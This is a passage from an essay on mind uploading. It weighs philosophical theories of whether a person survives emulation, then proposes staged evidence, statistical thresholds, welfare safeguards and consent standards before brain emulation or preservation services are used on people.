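Suppose an emulation of a woman passes every test so far and really does have her kind of experience. She may still have died on the day of the scan. Whether she did is the question at level 6c of Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder, and the answer depends on what "the same" means. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit explains two meanings with billiard balls. Two white balls can be exactly alike, or qualitatively identical, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it looks different, but it is numerically identical to the earlier ball, meaning it is one and the same ball. Someone facing a scan wants to know whether she will wake up afterwards, so it is little comfort to hear that somebody exactly like her will.

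Even if functionalism about experience is true, a perfect match in organization doesn't guarantee that an emulation is the original person. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organization and, on his view, the same kind of experiences. But if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead.

### Two people with one past

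Chalmers then imagines a scan that leaves the original unharmed. The next day there are two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in a computer. Both remember being Dave, and both could claim his house and his friends. Most people would side with BioDave, and Chalmers builds the case for pessimism on that reaction:

1. If the original survives the scan, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the original either.
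3. So Dave does not survive a destructive upload.

The second premise is plausible because DigiDave is the same in both cases, which differ only in what happened to a body in another room.

Schneider and Mandik, in *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, use an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has a brain tumour, uploads himself to escape it and wakes up on the operating table, still in his old body. Schneider and Mandik think he should have expected this. Ordinary objects move along continuous paths, and Jake's brain never moved. An ordinary object also can't be in several places at once, but technicians could load Jake's upload into several android bodies.

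Copying is a problem for the claim that an emulation is the same person, even when scanning destroys the original brain. A team could start the same emulation on two computers. The two would soon have different experiences, so they would be two people, and they couldn't both be numerically identical to the person whose brain the team scanned.

### What makes someone the same person

On one common view, a person continues to exist through psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and traits in which earlier states cause later ones. The view requires only a chain because memories fade. A woman of eighty may remember being forty but nothing of her childhood, while at forty she still remembered being ten. The philosopher Eric Olson explains that this view appeals to people who hope to upload because the emulation's mental states would resemble theirs and come from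 theirs, much as a person's states today come from yesterday's.

The kind of cause may matter. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber distinguishes a wide version of the view, which allows any causal route, from a narrow version, which requires the same brain to keep sustaining the mind. Weber thinks the narrow version is arguably the standard one. Biological theorists hold instead that a person is a human animal and lasts as long as that animal lives.

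Closest-continuer theorists say that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. They can therefore reject Chalmers's second premise by saying that Dave is BioDave if BioDave exists and DigiDave if not. But then whether DigiDave is Dave could depend on an event in another building, the destruction of the original. Two emulations made from one scan would also be equally close to Dave, so neither would be the closest.

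Parfit argues that identity may not be what matters. He imagines that either half of his brain could support a normal mental life, and that surgeons move each half into a separate body just like his own. If only one transplant succeeded, he would survive, since people have survived losing the use of half their brain. If both succeed, he can't be both of the resulting people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. But his relation to each is the same as it would have been if the other transplant had failed, so he concludes that he has lost nothing that matters, even though neither person is him.

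Parfit also argues that a person's continued existence just consists in physical and psychological facts, so if those facts don't matter in themselves, it can't matter that they add up to something we call "the same person". The philosopher Mark Johnston replies that they may matter precisely because they add up to someone's survival. Parfit thinks Johnston is treating language as more important than reality.

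Chalmers regards Parfit's approach as the optimist's best answer to the duplication case. On this approach, Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, though he is identical to neither. Whether Parfit's own essay supports uploading is less clear. He says that what matters is a future person who is psychologically continuous with him "and/or" has enough of his brain. An emulation could qualify if either condition is enough, but not if both are required, because a destructive scan leaves no working brain.

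Michael Cerullo's theory of branching identity goes further than Parfit's view by holding that Dave's identity itself continues in both branches, as long as the psychological structure does. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* defends this theory against the objection that the stream of consciousness stays in the original brain. If the theory is right, one branch should feel that it stayed put, so BioDave's feeling that he did isn't evidence against DigiDave also being Dave.

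The difficulty for Cerullo is logical. In the ordinary sense of identity,

$$\text{BioDave} = \text{Dave} \;\text{ and }\; \text{DigiDave} = \text{Dave} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{BioDave} = \text{DigiDave}$$

but the two can disagree, live in different cities and die on different days. A branching theorist has to use "identity" for a looser relation, more like descent from a common ancestor. It then becomes hard to say what the theory adds to Parfit's.

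Another response is to treat a mind as abstract. Mandik compares it to a novel, which remains one story however many copies a publisher prints. Schneider objects that abstract objects can't change or cause anything, while minds do both, so a mind is at most one running instance of a program. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract, and that a person could then have many instances, as a book has many copies. Goldwater adds that this is incompatible with the leading theories of personal identity, which assume that a mind is a particular thing.

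The table gives the likely verdicts, assuming that the copy is accurate and conscious.

| View | Scan destroys the original | Original survives the scan | Slow replacement of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Dies | Only the original is Dave | May survive, since the rest of the body lives on |
| Psychological, same brain required | Dies | Only the original is Dave | Survives, if the altered brain counts as the same one |
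| Psychological, any cause | Survives | Both qualify, but both can't be Dave | Survives |
| Closest continuer | Survives | Only the original is Dave | Survives |
| Branching identity | Survives | Both continue Dave's identity | Survives |

Philosophers' views on survival tend to follow their theories of personal identity. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that included a question about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a body and rebuilds it elsewhere from new matter. Of all respondents, 38 percent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 percent towards death. Among those who held a psychological view of identity, 67 percent leaned towards survival and 22 percent towards death, compared with 12 and 70 percent among those who held a biological view. The survey had no question about uploading.

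### Gradual replacement

Many people who would refuse a destructive scan feel safer about swapping neurons for chips one at a time. Chalmers, who had used gradual replacement to argue about experience, also applies it to survival. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with silicon that does the same job. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills him. But if Dave is the same person after each operation as before it, he is still the original Dave after 100 months, when his brain is entirely silicon. Someone who insists that one of the steps was fatal has to explain why the ordinary death of neurons isn't fatal too.

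Chalmers then speeds up the gradual replacement from months to hours, minutes and seconds, until the surgeons replace the whole brain at once. He sees no obvious point at which survival would turn into death, which gives him an argument for optimism about destructive uploading. He thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages are needed to preserve identity. A ship that gets new planks one by one remains the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before a destructive upload. He is reasonably confident that people would survive a gradual one.

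In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2015) argue that it is inconsistent to trust either gradual replacement or scan-and-copy without trusting the other. To make the comparison fair, they assume that both procedures produce artificial brains that are identical down to the atom. They connect the two through an intermediate case, instant replacement, in which tiny devices learn what every neuron does and then all take over at once when someone flips a switch.

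Instant replacement differs from scan-and-copy mainly in distance. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider objected to uploading because the person would have to jump from brain to computer without crossing the space between. Wiley and Koene answer that function jumps in every kind of replacement, because each device sits 0.01 to 0.1 millimetres from the neuron it replaces. They add up these jumps for the whole brain and get hundreds or thousands of kilometres. This sum proves little, since no single function jumps that far. Their simpler point still holds, because it would be odd if a person could survive a jump of a fraction of a millimetre but not one across a room.

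Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed. Finishing in 100 days means replacing about 10,000 neurons a second, and finishing in one day means replacing about a million a second. If speed decides who survives, either there is an exact rate above which the person dies, or a moderately fast procedure produces someone who is, say, 30 percent the old person and 70 percent a new one. Wiley and Koene find both options absurd, especially since the finished brains are identical. They add that nobody could ever detect a link between speed and identity, so the simpler theory is that speed doesn't affect identity.

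One objection is that a heap of sand also has no exact point at which it stops being a heap, yet a heap still differs from a single grain. Wiley and Koene answer that everyone agrees on that difference, whereas the dispute here is whether the two ends differ at all.

Weber argues that whether an object survives having its parts replaced depends on how quickly they are replaced. A car that gets new parts over the years is still the same car, but if a mechanic replaced every part overnight, the owner would have a new one. Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states bring about its later ones. If someone gathered the dust of a lost Michelangelo statue and put every grain back in its place, the result would be a replica, because the old statue did not produce it in the right way.

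In Weber's toy model, an object has 100 parts, and a new part counts as an old one after three units of time. Replacing one part per unit leaves 97 old parts at work at any moment, replacing five leaves 85, and replacing ten leaves 70. More generally, if the whole replacement takes time $T$ and a new part needs time $\tau$ to settle in, the share of old parts once the process is under way is

$$1 - \frac{\tau}{T} \qquad (T > \tau)$$

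The share is zero with instant replacement. For a brain, it depends entirely on $\tau$. If an artificial neuron settles in within a second, a one-day procedure keeps the share above 99.99 percent, but if it needs a month, a one-day procedure is no better than an instant one. Weber gives no figure for neurons, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure one, because the artificial neuron behaves the same before and after it settles in.

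Weber accepts that some cases in the middle may have no definite answer, but points out that the same is true of trees and cars. This is a good reply to the claim that preferring gradual replacement is baseless. Two objects can be identical atom for atom but have different histories, and history often decides which one is the original. To show that history also decides whether a person survives, Weber needs the further premise that survival requires the same brain or its gradual successor, which Weber admits philosophers dispute.

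The argument that either both procedures preserve the person or neither does can also lead to doubt about both. Corabi and Schneider came to doubt that a person would survive gradual replacement, because they think it raises the same problems as instant replacement. Parfit describes two similar operations in which surgeons replace all his brain cells with healthy replicas. In one, they work in 100 stages, removing some cells and inserting their replicas at each stage. In the other, they remove all the cells before inserting any replicas. He accepts that his brain continues to exist only in the staged operation. But he doesn't think the order of removal and insertion could matter in itself, so he can agree with Weber about the brain and still see no reason to prefer the staged operation.

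Actual emulation plans are further from gradual replacement than Wiley and Koene's thought experiment is. Wiley and Koene assume that scanning produces the same physical brain of artificial neurons that gradual replacement would, whereas the usual plan ends with a program on an ordinary computer. They believe a program would be enough, but that belief rests on functionalism, not on their argument about distance and speed. Nobody can yet replace a brain gradually, so anyone offered an upload in the near future would be offered a destructive scan.

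### What measurements can settle

Several facts that these theories depend on can be tested. Testers can measure how much of the person's memory, character and skill the emulation kept, and check where it got them. The source matters because psychological continuity requires the person's own earlier states to have caused the emulation's. A language model trained on the person's diary, for example, would have got them only from what the person wrote. Records can show whether the original is still alive and how many copies are running.

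These measurements can count heavily against survival. An emulation that kept none of the original's memories or character would not be the same person on any psychological view of identity. Partial losses are harder to judge, because nobody has a principled figure for how much an emulation can lose and still be the same person. Wiley and Koene point out that after surgeons remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, doctors and family say without hesitation that the patient survived.

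Even a perfect score on all these tests would not show which theory of personal identity is correct. The emulation's conviction that it is the same person is no more helpful as evidence than its claim to be conscious. It would remember the original's life up to the scan, so it would be sure that it had survived whether or not it was the same person.

Parfit makes the same point about replicas, and adds that we would learn nothing more if such cases really occurred. Being scanned oneself wouldn't help either. If the scan is fatal and the emulation is a different person, the original is no longer alive to notice, and the emulation still remembers walking into the clinic and concludes that it survived.

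Public opinion may eventually settle on an answer without better evidence. Chalmers expects that once people's friends and relatives have uploaded gradually and seem unchanged, most will accept it as survival. Mandik suggests that beings willing to bet on survival may make more copies of themselves and so outnumber the cautious. Nearly every upload would then believe that uploading preserves people, even if it doesn't, because the doubters would not have uploaded.

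The question of identity also differs from the question of experience. Parfit thinks there must be a real answer to whether an injured creature is in pain, even if nobody can find it out, but he thinks the question of identity need not have one. Once all the physical and psychological facts are known, asking whether the resulting person is "really" the original is like asking whether an audio system is still the same one after half its components have been replaced. A court might need a rule, but it would be choosing the rule rather than discovering it. On Parfit's view, a complete set of measurements leaves out nothing about what happened. On the biological view, or the psychological view that requires the same brain, a woman who agrees to a destructive scan dies, even if the emulation passes every test and sincerely tells her family that she survived.

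## What should be required before human use

No experiment can show whether a person would survive a destructive scan, because the answer depends on which theory of personal identity is right. But before offering anyone the procedure, researchers can learn how often it loses an animal's memories, and whether emulations stay stable for years or show signs of distress. No regulator appears to have said how much of this evidence it would require, and at least one company already has human uploads in mind. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) describes a successful upload as one that "should feel like you" and keeps your values, memories and relationships.

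### What researchers have proposed

Linssen and Koene make the most detailed proposal, a battery of tests covering the network's activity, the person's mental abilities and the person's memories. Testers would compare firing rates, the gaps between spikes and how tightly neurons synchronise. They would measure mental abilities with existing psychological tests. In the N-back task, a person watches a stream of letters and responds whenever one matches the letter a set number of steps earlier. In the Stroop test, the person sees a word such as "red" in green ink and has to name the ink colour. Testers would also assess skills from the person's profession.

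Linssen and Koene want testers to score how closely the emulation's results correspond to the person's, not how good they are. If the person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too, and an emulation that reads better than the original has failed. One simple way to put a number on this is

$$d_i = \frac{|E_i - P_i|}{s_i}$$

where $E_i$ is the emulation's score on test $i$, $P_i$ is the person's score before the scan, and $s_i$ is how much the person's score varies from one sitting to the next. If she scores 70 on a memory test, give or take 4, an emulation that scores 90 is as far off as one that scores 50.

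It is harder to combine the results. An average would hide a disaster, since an emulation could match the person on 99 tests and be unable to recognise faces. Requiring a pass on every test causes the opposite problem. If a perfect emulation has a 5 percent chance of failing each test by bad luck, its chance of passing 100 independent tests is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

The testers would reject nearly every perfect emulation. They could loosen each test so that a perfect emulation fails it only once in 2,000 attempts and passes all 100 tests about 95 percent of the time, but they would then miss more small faults. Linssen and Koene acknowledge that nobody has agreed on a standard battery of tests or on which scores are good enough, and they call even a comprehensive battery necessary but not sufficient.

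Zanichelli and colleagues want validated emulations of worms, larval fish and flies, partly to guide and justify the large investments that mammals would need. They would develop the tools for mammals at the same time. The Carboncopies Foundation wants anyone who claims to have made an upload to submit to peer review and release the code and data. It also wants testers to compare the model's internal activity with the animal's when the animal isn't performing a task, since a builder is less likely to have tuned the model for those periods.

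As of early December, Eon Systems doesn't appear to have published the fidelity framework it promised in March, though it may have shown drafts to other groups. The existing proposals don't specify how many animals researchers should emulate, for how long, or which results should make them stop.

### A sequence from worms to people

The table shows one way to fill that gap. Each row gives the evidence that should let researchers proceed and a result that should hold them back.

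| Stage | Evidence needed to go further | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | Emulations of individual worms predict the effects of silencing neurons and blocking neuropeptides, and keep what each worm learned | The emulations match ordinary activity but go wrong when researchers block peptides |
| Fruit fly | Blind testers match emulations to the right flies, and the emulations behave correctly in unfamiliar situations | Testers can tell the flies' sex or age from the emulations but not what each fly learned |
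| Larval zebrafish | Emulations built from a small sample of a fish's neurons predict the rest of its brain | Accuracy collapses unless the builders have recordings of most neurons |
| Mouse | Old and recent memories both survive, and emulations stay stable for as long as mice live | Seizures, memory loss or distress that nobody can explain |
| Larger mammal | The same results in a brain with billions of neurons | Failures become more common as brains get bigger |
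| Partial human prosthesis | Patients keep their abilities when an emulated circuit takes over from a damaged one | Patients report losses that the engineers' measurements don't explain |
| Whole human brain | The first volunteers' emulations pass sealed tests of memory and character, one volunteer at a time | Distress, or failure on the sealed tests |

Researchers haven't finished the first stage. In December 2025, Carboncopies wrote that there was no validated working model of any brain, even in animals with a few hundred neurons. The worm is the easiest animal in which to test whether a wiring diagram and a list of molecules are enough to build such a model, because a single laboratory can silence every neuron in turn.

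The main test for the fly is the blind matching experiment, because only that experiment addresses a particular individual. Researchers should also look for known signs of memory in the neural activity. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* gives the example of the "bump", a patch of activity in the fly's compass that marks which way it is facing.

A larval zebrafish's brain is small and transparent enough to film almost whole, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of single cells in large brains to remain limited for the foreseeable future. The builders of a human emulation would therefore have to infer most neurons' behaviour from structure. They can practise on the zebrafish by using only part of its recordings. Imaging reaches about 1.4 percent of a mouse's neurons, and the same share of the zebrafish's brain is about 1,400 cells. If builders with recordings of only those cells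 can predict how the others behave, the method has some chance of working in mammals.

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and a person has about 1,200 times as many. A macaque monkey has roughly 6 billion, so a person has only about 14 times as many as a macaque. Testing on macaques would expose problems that arise only in larger brains, such as a preservative that doesn't reach the middle of the brain in time.

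A partial prosthesis would connect an emulation of a small region to a living patient's brain. The patient could complain, compare life before and after, and have the device switched off, which nobody can do after a destructive scan. As with Schneider's chip test, an unexplained loss would mean the engineers had failed to copy something.

One objection to putting the worm first is that an emulation method might fail in worms and still work in mice, since most of the worm's neurons don't seem to fire spikes and it relies heavily on peptides. The stages should therefore delay human use without making laboratories that map mouse brains wait for success in worms. If a method fails in worms and researchers think they know why, they can test the explanation in a mammal and move on if it holds up.

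### How many successes are enough

Suppose a team emulates 30 mice and every emulation passes. The true failure rate could still be fairly high, because a lucky run of 30 isn't that unusual. If each emulation fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ animals is $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention is to rule out any $p$ that would make the result less than 5 percent likely, so the highest rate left is

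$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Animals | Failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |

A procedure with thirty perfect results could therefore still lose nearly one patient in ten. Three hundred perfect results would lower that limit to one in a hundred, a risk some patients would accept for heart surgery. Proofreading 300 flies at the rate for the first complete female fly brain and nerve cord would take about 11,600 person-years. If the 80-fold saving that Schons expects for mice also applied to flies, it would still take about 145 person-years.

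The formula also understates the possible failure rate in most real experiments, because it assumes that failures are independent and that testers notice every one. A team might scan ten mice, start 30 emulations of each, and report 300 successes. If failures come from the scan, the team has only ten independent results, and a failure rate of 26 percent is still possible. Or the tests might detect only half of all failures. A true failure rate of about 19 percent would then still be possible after tests on 30 animals detected none.

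These limits apply only to the kind of animal that the team tested. A million perfect fly emulations wouldn't give a failure rate for people, since emulating a human brain could fail for reasons that don't apply to flies.

The emulation also has to take the tests again months and years after the upload, because small errors can build up. Suppose that a slightly wrong learning rule strengthens the average synapse by 0.1 percent a day. An hour-long test would not detect the error, but after a year the average synapse would be about 44 percent too strong, because $1.001^{365} \approx 1.44$. Testing straight after the upload, as Linssen and Koene suggest, can't detect this drift.

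Even a year of testing is short compared with a human life. If 30 emulated mice each run for a simulated year without failing, and the failure rate is constant, it could still be 10 percent a year. At that rate, about 95 percent of emulations would fail within 30 years. Faster hardware would help, because a computer running at ten times normal speed can simulate a mouse's two-year life in about ten weeks. But real brains also change with age, so testers need living mice of every age for comparison. Once an emulation is older than any mouse, they have nothing to compare it with and can only look for obvious faults such as seizures.

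### Keeping the tests honest

Researchers can usually analyse an experiment in many ways, which gives them many chances to find a good result. If a worthless emulation has a 5 percent chance of looking good on any one measure, the chance that it looks good on at least one of 20 independent measures is 64 percent. The team should therefore publish its measures, pass marks, number of animals and stopping rules before it scans anything. It should also report every animal, including any whose scan went wrong halfway, because a patient told about 30 successes would also want to know about five other mice dropped as "technical failures".

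The builders should hand over a finished emulation before they learn the details of the tests. The Brain Emulation Challenge will work this way, because its organisers won't tell competitors what function they built into each synthetic brain. When the emulation is of a real animal, its recordings should also be mixed with second recordings of the living animal, and the people scoring them shouldn't know which are which.

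Another laboratory should then repeat the work with its own animals. It would also be worth having two teams independently build emulations from the same brain images, which could reveal problems that neither would find alone. If one team's emulated mouse remembers the way through a maze and the other's doesn't, the result depends partly on the modellers' choices. Either the images didn't contain enough information to determine the memory, or one team misread them.

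Testers can check the software with fewer resources. Linssen and Koene suggest comparing versions of the same emulation that differ in details such as the simulation's time step. If halving the step changes how the emulation behaves on average, the original step was too long. The check roughly doubles the computing, so an operator with thousands of customers would be tempted to skip it. Linssen and Koene suggest that regulations could set a minimum fidelity, and that operators should be liable if a poor simulation harms the person it runs.

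### What existing rules can contribute

In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on computational models that companies use to support applications for medical devices, such as a simulation of the stresses on a heart valve. Under this guidance, companies should state the model's "context of use", meaning its exact role in answering a particular question. They should then judge the risk of relying on the model and provide more evidence for riskier uses. The risk depends on how much the decision rests on the model and how much harm a wrong decision would do.

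The FDA's approach would be useful for emulations because it ties the evidence to the claim. A company might show that its emulated brains are good at predicting which drugs prevent seizures, but that would show almost nothing about whether they preserve a patient's memories. A human upload would also carry the highest possible risk, because the decision to scan would rest almost entirely on the model's quality and a mistake would kill the patient. But the FDA wrote its guidance for models that inform a decision about a patient, so it doesn't help with a model that is supposed to be the patient.

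Drug trials protect people in a different way. Developers normally test a drug in two species of animal, then give the first volunteers a dose far below the one that harmed the animals. These precautions don't always work. In 2006, six healthy men in London received an antibody called TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated, and all six suffered multiple organ failure. The staff had dosed them minutes apart. European regulators later advised waiting to see how each of the first volunteers reacts before dosing the next.

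Whoever runs the first human emulations could copy that rule by waiting at least a year between volunteers. They couldn't copy the low dose, because nobody can undergo 1 percent of a destructive scan and then decide whether to continue. A partial prosthesis is the closest equivalent to a low dose, which is the main reason to test one before emulating a whole brain.

The 2025 Asilomar Conference on neural organoids dealt with some of the same problems. Neural organoids are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human stem cells, and the largest have one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee. According to the conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, participants thought current organoids were unlikely to be sentient but wanted to start monitoring them anyway. They set no rules but proposed "review triggers", combinations of size,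 complexity and function that would require an ethics review instead of a simple report. For animals with transplanted human tissue, some participants wanted reviewers to consider which signs of distress should end an experiment.

Review triggers would suit emulations because the people who build them know exactly what they contain. The first emulation that learns, the first of a vertebrate and the first with working pain circuits could each trigger a review. The conference also pointed out that review committees consider one proposal at a time, while professional guidelines on stem cells have had three substantial revisions in 18 years. Emulation is moving faster than that, with several groups putting connectome-based brains into virtual bodies in 2026 alone.

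Existing research ethics committees may have no authority over emulations. US federal rules on human research define a human subject as a living individual, so they wouldn't protect someone whose brain a company scanned after they were legally dead. Committees on animal research oversee living animals, so a laboratory that needs permission to shock a mouse could shock an emulated one any number of times without asking anyone.

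### The welfare of failed emulations

In a 2014 paper on the ethics of brain emulation, Sandberg proposed that, as a precaution, researchers assume an emulation could have any mental property the original had and treat it accordingly. An experimenter who would give a living mouse a painkiller should do the equivalent for an emulated mouse. The emulated painkiller might even work better, because software lets the experimenter silence the pain circuits completely and without side effects. Sandberg cautioned that this works only if researchers know all the circuits involved in suffering.

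A failed emulation may need this protection more than a good one. Linssen and Koene suggest that low-fidelity emulations could be prone to mental disorders, including ones that don't occur in nature. A failed emulation may also be unable to ask for help. If the fault is in the circuits for speech or movement, the emulation might be in agony while its virtual body lies still, and an observer would see only a model that doesn't work.

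Before starting an emulation, its builders should record what the original person's brain does during pain and panic, and program the emulation to pause if the same activity lasts longer than a set time. Pausing is much less drastic than deleting, as long as the operator saves the emulation's state. The builders could also start the emulation in something like deep sleep, check its basic activity, and wake it only if that looks right. These precautions would not detect suffering that takes an unfamiliar form.

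The tests themselves could do harm. Suppose someone gives an emulated fly a 15 percent chance of having experiences and runs 1,000 copies. If the uncertainty is about whether software can feel, there is a 15 percent chance that all 1,000 copies feel something, rather than an expectation that about 150 do. Long runs to detect drift increase the possible harm, and so does faster hardware, which could produce years of distress in weeks. Silencing the pain circuits reduces the risk but changes the brain under test. The best compromise is probably to silence them by default and require a separate justification for every experiment that needs them.

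An emulated person might ask for the simulation to end. Linssen and Koene compare ending a suffering person's simulation and destroying the backups to euthanasia. They note that operators may follow different moral rules. A volunteer would need to know the operator's rules before the scan.

### Consent, and the companies already selling preservation

A volunteer for a destructive scan should hear how many animals the team has emulated, how many emulations failed, and which kinds of memory the tests covered. She should also hear that, according to some serious theories of identity, she will die and someone else will wake up. An independent doctor could ask her to explain this in her own words. She would then have to leave instructions about how many copies anyone may run, who may alter them, and when to pause them.

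Unlike ordinary consent, those instructions may have been given on someone else's behalf, because the emulation may be a different person from the woman. Even if the emulation is her, she may have changed her mind. Either way, the emulation's own wishes should count once it can express them. Linssen and Koene suggest that it might own the hardware it runs on, much as people own their bodies.

Participants at Asilomar discussed donors who might worry that an organoid grown from their cells would keep some of their memories, which the participants considered scientifically implausible. But the purpose of an emulation is to keep the donor's memories, so a general agreement to donate tissue for research can't be enough.

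No company offers to run a person as an emulation, but several preserve brains in the hope that someone will. Nectome, in Oregon, makes the most ambitious claims. Fortune (2018) reported that its original procedure would begin while the customer was still alive, and that its founders called it "100% fatal". Soon afterwards, *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018) reported that the MIT Media Lab had ended a subcontract with the company, which had taken more than $200,000 in deposits.

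Nectome now waits until a client is legally dead before starting preservation. Its founder, Aurelia Song, says in the company's *Less Dead* (March 2026) that preservation has to begin within 12 minutes of death, so clients have to plan it in advance and use medical aid in dying. A dying client swallows prescribed drugs, and after a clinician declares death, staff pump fixative through the blood vessels and store the body at −32°C. Harms, a customer who visited the company, reports in *Nectome* that the price is $250,000, though early buyers paid far less. As of April 2026, Nectome had not yet carried out the procedure on a client.

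Harms wants the company to succeed but thinks there is a 45 percent chance that at least a quarter of its procedures will go wrong. The pigs in its experiments were young and healthy, and they didn't die from oral drugs, which can take an hour or more to kill. The same gap between animals and people misled the designers of the 2006 antibody trial.

Song writes that Nectome has enough evidence to claim that it preserves all the information needed for revival. The neuroscientists whom Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed were far less sure that even ideal preservation keeps memories. Nectome's images are good evidence only that it preserves the structure of synapses in animals.

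Other providers offer less. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* lists chemical fixation of the brain for $45,000 and of the whole body for $100,000. The company often flies technicians to the patient, which must usually take far longer than Nectome's 12 minutes. It also has a form that lets relatives sign up someone who may never have wanted to be preserved, let alone emulated.

Standards for brain preservation are starting to appear. *Setting standards for brain preservation quality* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, 2025), a proposal the Brain Preservation Foundation published in *Standards & Accreditation* in June 2025, builds on the foundation's earlier prize, which required teams to preserve the structure of the neurons throughout a whole brain. The foundation's website warns that quality control varies between providers. Nectome hoped to win accreditation and preserve its first clients in 2026.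 In an October 2025 survey of 334 US physicians, reported by epocrates, Zeleznikow-Johnston found enough openness to preservation to argue for clearer laws on what doctors may do before and after death.

Aid in dying is the hardest part of consent. Harms says that in Oregon two doctors have to agree that the patient has less than six months to live, and the patient has to ask more than once over at least 15 days. These safeguards test whether someone wants to die, and weren't designed for someone who sees an early death as the way to go on living. Because most natural deaths happen too slowly or unpredictably for a 12-minute limit, a client has a reason to choose death weeks or months sooner. Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig to People* (2026) reports that ethicists see a conflict with the law's intent.

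Nectome asks clients which kinds of revival they would accept. Song describes someone who agrees to a destructive upload only after 1,000 people have done it and liked it. The requirement of 1,000 predecessors is useful, since no failures among them would put the failure rate below about 0.3 percent. Asking whether they liked it is less useful, since every emulation would believe it had survived.

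### When the alternative is death

A person with six months to live has much less to lose than a healthy one. Suppose that a destructive scan would cost her those six months, and that a successful emulation would give her another 50 years. If she simply compares expected years of life, she should accept any chance of success above

$$\frac{0.5}{50} = 1\%$$

By this reasoning, it would be cruel to make her wait for 300 successful mice. In the US, the Right to Try Act of 2018 already lets dying patients who have run out of approved treatments ask for drugs that regulators haven't approved.

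The calculation leaves out the possibility that the emulation suffers. If there is also a 5 percent chance of ten years of misery, and a year of misery cancels out a good year, the expected loss is another six months, and the chance of success has to reach 2 percent. Nobody can estimate the chance of misery or the chance of success to within a factor of ten. The Right to Try Act applies only to drugs that have completed a first trial in people, so it offers no precedent for a procedure that nobody has tried on a mouse.

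Selling an unproven service also affects people other than the buyer. Harms quotes Kenneth Hayworth, who in 2015 asked cryonics companies to stop offering services until they could show in an animal that their methods preserved the fine structure of the whole brain. Hayworth thought that selling unproven methods made it impossible for mainstream scientists to discuss the subject civilly. The patient advocates at Asilomar didn't want organoid research to slow down, but they had watched unregulated stem cell clinics exploit desperate families.

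The strongest reply is that, if preservation works, a dying person's brain can be preserved while researchers test emulation in mice and monkeys. Her dying is then a reason to preserve her now, but not to scan her or start the emulation now. A low bar for preservation could be reasonable, provided that the company is honest about the odds and preservation doesn't shorten her life. The bar for running an emulation should stay high, because she loses little by waiting and an emulation run too early might suffer.

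Waiting also carries a risk, since companies go bankrupt and freezers fail. If a stored brain has a 1 percent chance of being lost each year, about 10 percent are lost in a decade. But if another ten years of animal work raised the chance of a successful emulation from 10 to 50 percent, the person's overall chance would still rise from 10 to about 45 percent. It makes sense to go ahead once further research would improve the odds no more than continued storage would reduce them.
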